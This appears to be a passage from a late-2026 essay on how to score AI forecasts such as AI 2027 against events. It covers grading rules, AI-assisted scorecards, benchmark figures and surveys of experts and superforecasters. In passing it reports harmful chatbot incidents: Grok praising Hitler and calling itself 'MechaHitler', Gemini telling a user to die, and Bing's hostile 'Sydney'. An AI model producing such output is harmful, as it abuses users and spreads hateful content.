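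Scenarios are also hard to grade because the grader has to decide which passage a real event matches. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws, an ability that had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares this with a passage in which Agent-1 becomes a good hacker in late 2025. *AI 2027 Tracker* compares it with Agent-2 in early 2027. The event is a few months late by the first comparison and most of a year early by the second.

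The tracker's main conclusion is that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. That conclusion relies partly on this match, but finding thousands of security flaws is itself a capability. The evidence fits a simpler description, in which AI became good at hacking sooner than the scenario predicted and improved more slowly than it predicted on some coding tests.

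Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner did better on technology than on politics because computing and spending follow regular trends, whereas elections and coalitions do not. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review whose authors grade their own forecasts, gives his explanation mixed support. With half credit for partial hits, its forecasts from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics, but also 67% on policy and only 44% on hardware. The samples are tiny, with only four forecasts on geopolitics, where turning one miss into a hit would have raised the score to 63%.

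### Whether "on track" counts as a hit

The tracker's author adds the confirmed, ahead and on-track claims together and gets 51%. The same 53 verdicts can produce very different scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count only confirmed claims | 14 ÷ 53 | 26% |
| Count confirmed, ahead and on-track claims | 27 ÷ 53 | 51% |
| Also leave out claims that nobody can test yet | 27 ÷ 44 | 61% |
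| Also give half credit for "emerging" claims | 33.5 ÷ 44 | 76% |
| Leave out both untestable and "emerging" claims | 27 ÷ 31 | 87% |

"On track" is a reasonable grade for a claim about a rate of growth, because anyone can check the rate at any time. Giving that grade to an event that is not yet due is a prediction that the event will happen. Two of Edison's three on-track grades are for rates, the growth of computing power and of investment. The third is for Aschenbrenner's claim that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025/26, which will have to be graded true or false by the end of this year.

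Which claims a scorecard leaves out can affect its result as much as how it labels the rest. Edison thought AI revenue was behind schedule and doubted that the "shocking" leap in ability Aschenbrenner predicted had arrived as he described it, but neither claim is among the eight Edison graded. Of the graded claims given a verdict, three were on track and one was wrong, so 75% were on track. Counting the two omitted claims as misses would lower that to 50%.

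The State of AI Report has a clearer rule. A partial hit is a forecast that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event, the company involved or a threshold. The report gives its score with and without half credit for partial hits. Its ten forecasts from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, for a score of 20% without half credit and 45% with it. The report says partial hits deserve suspicion because its authors grade their own forecasts.

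### How much an AI grader decided

Several scorecards relied heavily on AI models. Harris wrote the prompts and chose the framing, Claude did the analysis, and Google's Gemini critiqued it in two rounds. Edison used Claude to gather evidence for each verdict and help with the writing, but takes responsibility for the grades. The tracker's AI agents collect evidence and draft updates every week, and its author approves each status change.

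People still influenced Harris's results through their choice of questions. A commenter pointed out that a US–China arms race was central to Aschenbrenner's argument but had received little attention, and Harris added a section on it. When another reader thought the verdict on revenue was too harsh, with the deadline still months away, Harris agreed that it seemed harsh and softened the wording. Harris posted Claude's reply to the critic about the details of China's AI industry and admitted to not having a developed view, so nobody with an independent opinion was checking the AI's answer in that exchange.

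Human approval is a stronger safeguard when the reviewer can reject an update for a stated reason. Each claim has its own page on the tracker, which lists evidence on both sides and what would change the claim's status, so outsiders can check the decision. AI graders may share a bias toward whatever the web covers most, and company announcements are easier to find than unpublicized failures. A second model trained on much the same material would not necessarily detect this bias.

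The scorecards also draw on each other. Edison cites Delisle's audit in grading computing power and Harris in discussing revenue. The tracker's author checks statuses against the AI Futures Project's own grading where possible, then reports that the overall result broadly matches it. Some of the agreement between scorecards comes from these shared sources, which makes it weaker evidence than agreement between independent scorecards.

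### One forecast under four rules

The table below applies four rules to *AI 2027*'s forecast of 85% on the SWE-bench Verified coding test by mid-2025. It uses the AI Futures Project's figures of 72% at the start, 74.5% in mid-2025 and 81% at the end of the year.

| Rule | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit or miss | Miss | Miss |
| Error in points | 10.5 points short | 4 points short |
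| Share of the predicted gain | 19% | 69% |
| Months late | Not yet known | Not yet known; later estimate 10 to 12 |

Hit-or-miss grading is the hardest to manipulate, but it treats a score of 84% the same as no progress. Giving half credit for any progress short of the threshold has a similar weakness, since 74.5% and 84% would both earn half a point.

The error in points makes the forecast look better than it was. *AI 2027* predicted 85% and the actual score was 74.5%, a miss of 10.5 points. But AI was already at 72% when the forecast began, so a prediction of no change would have missed by only 2.5 points.

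The share of the predicted gain avoids this by giving no credit for earlier progress, but it is very sensitive to the starting score, which *AI 2027* did not state. Readers proposed two alternative starting scores. One was the top score on the benchmark's public leaderboard, about 65% at publication. The other was a score obtained with "parallel compute", in which a model attempts each problem several times and a scoring program picks one answer.

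| Scores used | Start | Mid-2025 | Share of the predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's grading | 72% | 74.5% | 19% |
| Public leaderboard | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Parallel compute | 70.3% | 80.2% | 67% |

*Checking in on AI-2027* counted results that used parallel compute, so it credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% in late September, three points below the forecast and a month late. One commenter replied that the number of attempts was unknown, that they could cost more than paying a person, and that the scoring program might not work on other software. These are good objections to treating the score as a measure of what AI can do cheaply, but they matter less if it is meant to show what AI can do at all. In that case, the starting score and the result must both come from parallel compute.

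The most natural way to score a forecast about dates is to count how many months late it was, but nobody can do this until the event happens. In a later comment on the October check, the tracker's author wrote that the 85% threshold had probably been crossed 10 to 12 months after the mid-2025 target, though differences between test setups made this uncertain. The deadline is also ambiguous. One of the scenario's authors said in a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* that "mid-2025" meant the end of August, but admitted that they had never made this clear.

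If the tracker's author was counting from midyear, moving the deadline to the end of August shortens the delay to 8 to 10 months. The move changes the pace even more. AI took 13 to 15 months from publication to reach 85%. *AI 2027* allowed 3 months with a midyear deadline, a pace of about 0.2x, or 5 months with an end-of-August deadline, a pace of 0.33x to 0.38x.

The scenario's other numerical forecast for mid-2025 was a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. The best score in July was about 45%. By October researchers had moved to a corrected version of the test, on which an agent built with GPT-5 scored 70%. The October check treated the two versions as equivalent, but OpenAI's Operator had scored 38% on the old version and 31% on the new one, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 28% and 36%. Because the scores shifted by seven or eight points in opposite directions, the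 evidence doesn't support a verdict as precise as "one month late."

The fairest way to record the SWE-bench forecast publicly is as a miss, alongside the starting score and the share of the predicted gain achieved by the deadline. For someone revising a forecast, it is more useful to know how many months late the predicted score arrived, as long as the deadline is clear.

### When the wording leaves the verdict open

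*AI 2027* predicted that in late 2025, AI in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Its examples of those earlier incidents were Google's Gemini telling a user to die and the hostile behavior of "Sydney", Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler".

The AI Futures Project called this a potential counterexample. But a footnote in the scenario had limited the prediction to incidents that users did not deliberately provoke. Users had provoked only some of Grok's behavior, so the project wrote that it was unclear how much the incident should count.

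The date is also a problem, because the incident happened in July, which falls in the scenario's mid-2025 chapter, and the prediction appears in the next chapter. A strict grader could therefore ignore the incident even if nobody had prompted Grok. "So extreme" is also undefined, although few people would call a chatbot's praise of Hitler milder than the examples.

The footnote was in the original text, so it is not an excuse added afterwards. But it does not cover cases where the prompting explains only part of an incident. Edison grades ambiguous claims by what a careful reader would have understood at the time. By that standard this claim is closer to a miss, because the passage suggests that companies no longer had such embarrassments. Excluding it as unclear would remove a likely failure from the record.

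A single adverb can have the same effect. *AI 2027* said developers would "frequently" update their models, and the authors considered this correct because companies were releasing new versions more often. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading had taken "frequently" to mean new training every day or week, and gave the prediction a B or B-minus because nobody had defined the term.

### Whether the early hits were easy

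Steve Newman argues in his newsletter, Second Thoughts, that even a perfect score for 2025 and 2026 might reveal little about 2027, because people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect slower, messier progress predict much the same events until AI becomes extremely capable. A reader of the newsletter described *AI 2027* as two stories, one of fairly normal progress until early 2027 and one of a huge jump afterwards.

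The AI 2027 team accepts much of this. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with two prominent critics, who expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived. But when Newman wrote that the two views "do not diverge" before then, Lifland objected that this would mean no earlier evidence could favor either. Newman changed it to "do not diverge much".

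The best reply to the skeptics is that some slower forecasts have already proved wrong. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that through the end of 2027, AI would not substantially speed up software projects and would make important scientific breakthroughs only by accident. OpenAI's proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function contradicts the second claim, at least in mathematics, more than a year before the deadline. The first claim also looks weak because agents have completed projects that would take one person months, although measurements of their effect on ordinary teams still conflict.

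However, in a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lifland had largely agreed with the forecast about breakthroughs, accepting it as part of his median expectation. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore surprised Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as well as a skeptic. They are strong evidence against a slow path, but the scenario gets little credit for them.

Invented numbers show how much early hits can change a forecast. Suppose a reader in 2025 considered three paths and estimated how likely each was to produce a record like that of 2025 and 2026:

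| Path | Chance before | Chance of producing the record | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | 30% | 5% | 3% |
| Progress continues steadily | 50% | 70% | 67% |
| An explosion begins in 2027 or 2028 | 20% | 80% | 30% |

The chance of an explosion rises by half, almost entirely because a stall has become much less likely. The odds of an explosion relative to steady progress rise only from 0.40 to 0.46. The early record should therefore make someone who expected a stall reconsider, but barely change the mind of someone who already expected steady progress.

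FutureSearch made a small revision of this kind in April 2026. Its forecasters had been more cautious than the scenario's authors and had found the scenario farfetched. A year later they found many of the parallels unnerving, but they moved their forecast for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031.

Some of those parallels would have been hard to predict. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and a federal judge later blocked the designation. FutureSearch compares this with the scenario's account of May 2027, when "AI safety sympathizers" lose their influence or their jobs. The political logic is similar, but the scenario describes individuals and the real dispute was between the government and a company, so this is a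 partial hit at best. FutureSearch acknowledges that it has no way to measure how accurate a story is.

Not all the early forecasts were easy. The SWE-bench forecast was far too high, and respondents to a separate survey also overestimated the score, predicting 88% by the end of 2025. The safest claims were general ones, such as that agents would be unreliable and that companies would train models to follow written rules. Correct general claims deserve less credit than correct numerical forecasts, because forecasters with very different expectations would have made the same general claims.

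A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* said his disagreement with the scenario was about January 2027, when Agent-2 makes human help with AI research useful but no longer necessary. The best early evidence on a disagreement like his is how much AI already speeds up research, which is also the measure at issue in the dispute over the authors' 17% score. More benchmark scores from 2026 will not settle it. In February, the AI Futures Project expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with high confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

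## How other forecasters did over the same period

A forecast that missed by a year may still have been the best one available. A reader who doubted *AI 2027* in April 2025 had to rely on some other forecast, even if that was only the assumption that little would change, and it may have done worse. Several groups collected numerical predictions in advance, so anyone can check them against the same events.

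In a 2022 forecasting tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) were about equally accurate on short-run questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but neither beat simple algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extended trend lines for 2025 and 2026, which is a hard method to beat.

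### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Starting in late 2024, AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents therefore shared much of the essays' outlook, and their answers do not represent what skeptics expected.

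| Measure | Latest value when people answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is an expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
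| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median respondent's forecast was too high on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents had reasoned that companies were training their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway mark.

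The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) notes that the new score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards forecast about 10 points too high, and the two errors largely canceled out in the combined median.

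Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure. The three companies' actual run rate at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained it, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

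*AI 2027* was more accurate than the survey on revenue. Its forecast for the leading company at the end of 2025 was about 10% too low. It came out a few months after the survey, when newer figures were available. The survey was more accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where its median was 7 points too high and *AI 2027*'s mid-2025 forecast was 10.5 points too high.

Several of the scenario's creators also took part in the survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo answered before o3, when the task was harder, and came 8th among the 138 people who did the same. These are strong results, but the list includes only staff who agreed to be named. Their colleague Lifland also chose the scoring method and decided how to resolve the questions, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard.

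Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected them earlier, though the difference could easily be chance. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive if they disagree about how much those scores matter.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists for forecasts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel had 339 experts when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described its early results. LEAP started in June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* came out, so its members had slightly more information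 than was available when the scenario was written.

The median expert predicted a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. But Todd reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026.

That comparison needs a correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that fixed errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 58% on the old version. Some of the rise in scores therefore comes from repairs to the test, and it is uncertain how much the experts underestimated AI. They did underestimate it, since AI went on to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

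The experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. This happened about a year later. Under the panel's rules, though, the question resolves "yes" only after credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. Those reports could take several years, so a forecaster who gave low odds for the end of 2027 might still be scored as correct even though AI had already done it.

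The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a test of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed in December 2025. A commenter on the post noted that the test had 15 problems, so the model had solved five. A few more or fewer would have changed the score a lot, but the experts hadn't expected AI to do that well for another five years.

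In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes three days before the survey closed.

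The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run average but is slower than the recent trend. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is roughly estimated at 10 hours, about three times the experts' forecast for year end. If that estimate is right, the model has passed the eight-hour mark, which experts expected around 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037.

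Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined run rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but You and Bye put it at $105 billion in August.

Despite these misses, the median forecast for AGI among the panel's experts was 2050 as of the spring, assuming it arrives this century. The panel's definition is demanding, since a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on nearly all their tasks, at no more than five times their cost.

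### AI researchers and individual forecasters

The largest miss came from AI researchers. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054, which was 28 years too late.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' answers to such questions depend heavily on wording, and that people optimistic about AI may be more likely to respond. If optimists were overrepresented, the typical researcher expected even slower progress. The LEAP experts put the chance by 2040 above 50%, but they answered about half a year later and could also count problems that AI only helped to solve.

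Forecasters who followed the evidence closely also underestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, because the very fast progress he had thought plausible for 2025 had not happened. He expected the 50% time horizon to double every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. Astra's horizon was already about one work week in September 2026, so even at his doubling rate it would reach two weeks by March 2027.

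Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her estimate in case the recent speedup was real. Seven weeks later, after METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra said her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours.

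Her first forecast now looks too low and her second too high. A 40-hour work week is at the top of her January range, which ran from about 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 at the 80th, and one result at the edge of such a range is not a serious miss. The second forecast could still prove right if a stronger model appears in December, though she also doubted that METR would have tasks long enough to measure it.

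Todd made a similar mistake. In early 2025 he could not tell whether progress would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. This is sensible when either trend could continue, but the forecasts will be too slow if the faster one does.

### Todd's ranking

In October 2026, Todd compared these groups over the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. He thought superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. He considered *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, because events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. He thought company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

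He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has a stake in the conclusion. But he also reports his own errors, including his forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

His choice of measures favors forecasters who predicted fast progress. Much of his evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest, and he does not score the tests of judgment on which the best models still do badly. Much of the case that everyone underestimated the pace of progress also depends on results from 2026. If he had stopped at the end of 2025, the AI Digest respondents would have looked about right on benchmarks, and the AI Futures Project would have graded its scenario at 65%.

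One of Todd's examples may instead show forecasters overestimating growth. Most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of their work at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues explain that the LEAP panel had seen a baseline of 2% for late 2024, from a study whose revised estimate has a midpoint of 4.1%. If Todd's 5.7% is comparable with that study, use grew by only about 40% when forecasters had expected it to double, and their forecast was too low because the baseline was too low.

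His order for the bottom of the ranking is also shaky. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts in LEAP's first surveys, but by spring 2026 they forecast longer time horizons than experts did and earlier dates for both the eight-hour mark and AGI. Both groups' errors were much larger than the gap between their forecasts.

How well company leaders did depends on which of their statements are counted. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. A year after that deadline, AI still does worse than people at many tasks. At Davos in early 2025, Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. It is too early to judge that prediction.

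Todd's rule allows for a delay of up to a year, which can be a large error in a short-term forecast by the leaders. An event that takes 18 months instead of six has arrived at 0.33x the predicted pace, well below his figure for *AI 2027*. With the same proportional error, an event predicted to take five years would take 15.

Aggressive forecasts of revenue were also too high. Todd's median forecast for the combined revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate would have to more than double between August and the end of the year to reach it. The superforecasters predicted $90 billion, which was too low but much closer.

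Cautious forecasters did best on economic effects. Most of them expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. But Todd had predicted the same, and *AI 2027* did not predict an economic boom by the end of 2026 either. Its main claim about jobs concerned junior programmers, and the LEAP experts were close to the scenario on that too. They expected, at the median, that beginners would remain around 7% of new hires at the biggest technology companies, half the share of 2023.

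Adding economic measures would therefore narrow the gap between *AI 2027* and the cautious panels, but *AI 2027* would still score higher. Suppose *AI 2027* scores 80% on technical measures and a cautious panel 40%, and both score 100% on economic ones. If the two categories count equally, the averages are 90% and 70%. Company leaders would fare worse, because some of them predicted economic effects that did not arrive on time. Altman, for example, wrote that agents might change companies' output in 2025.

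A correct forecast of little economic change also deserves limited credit. GDP and employment rarely move much in 18 months, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have made the same prediction.
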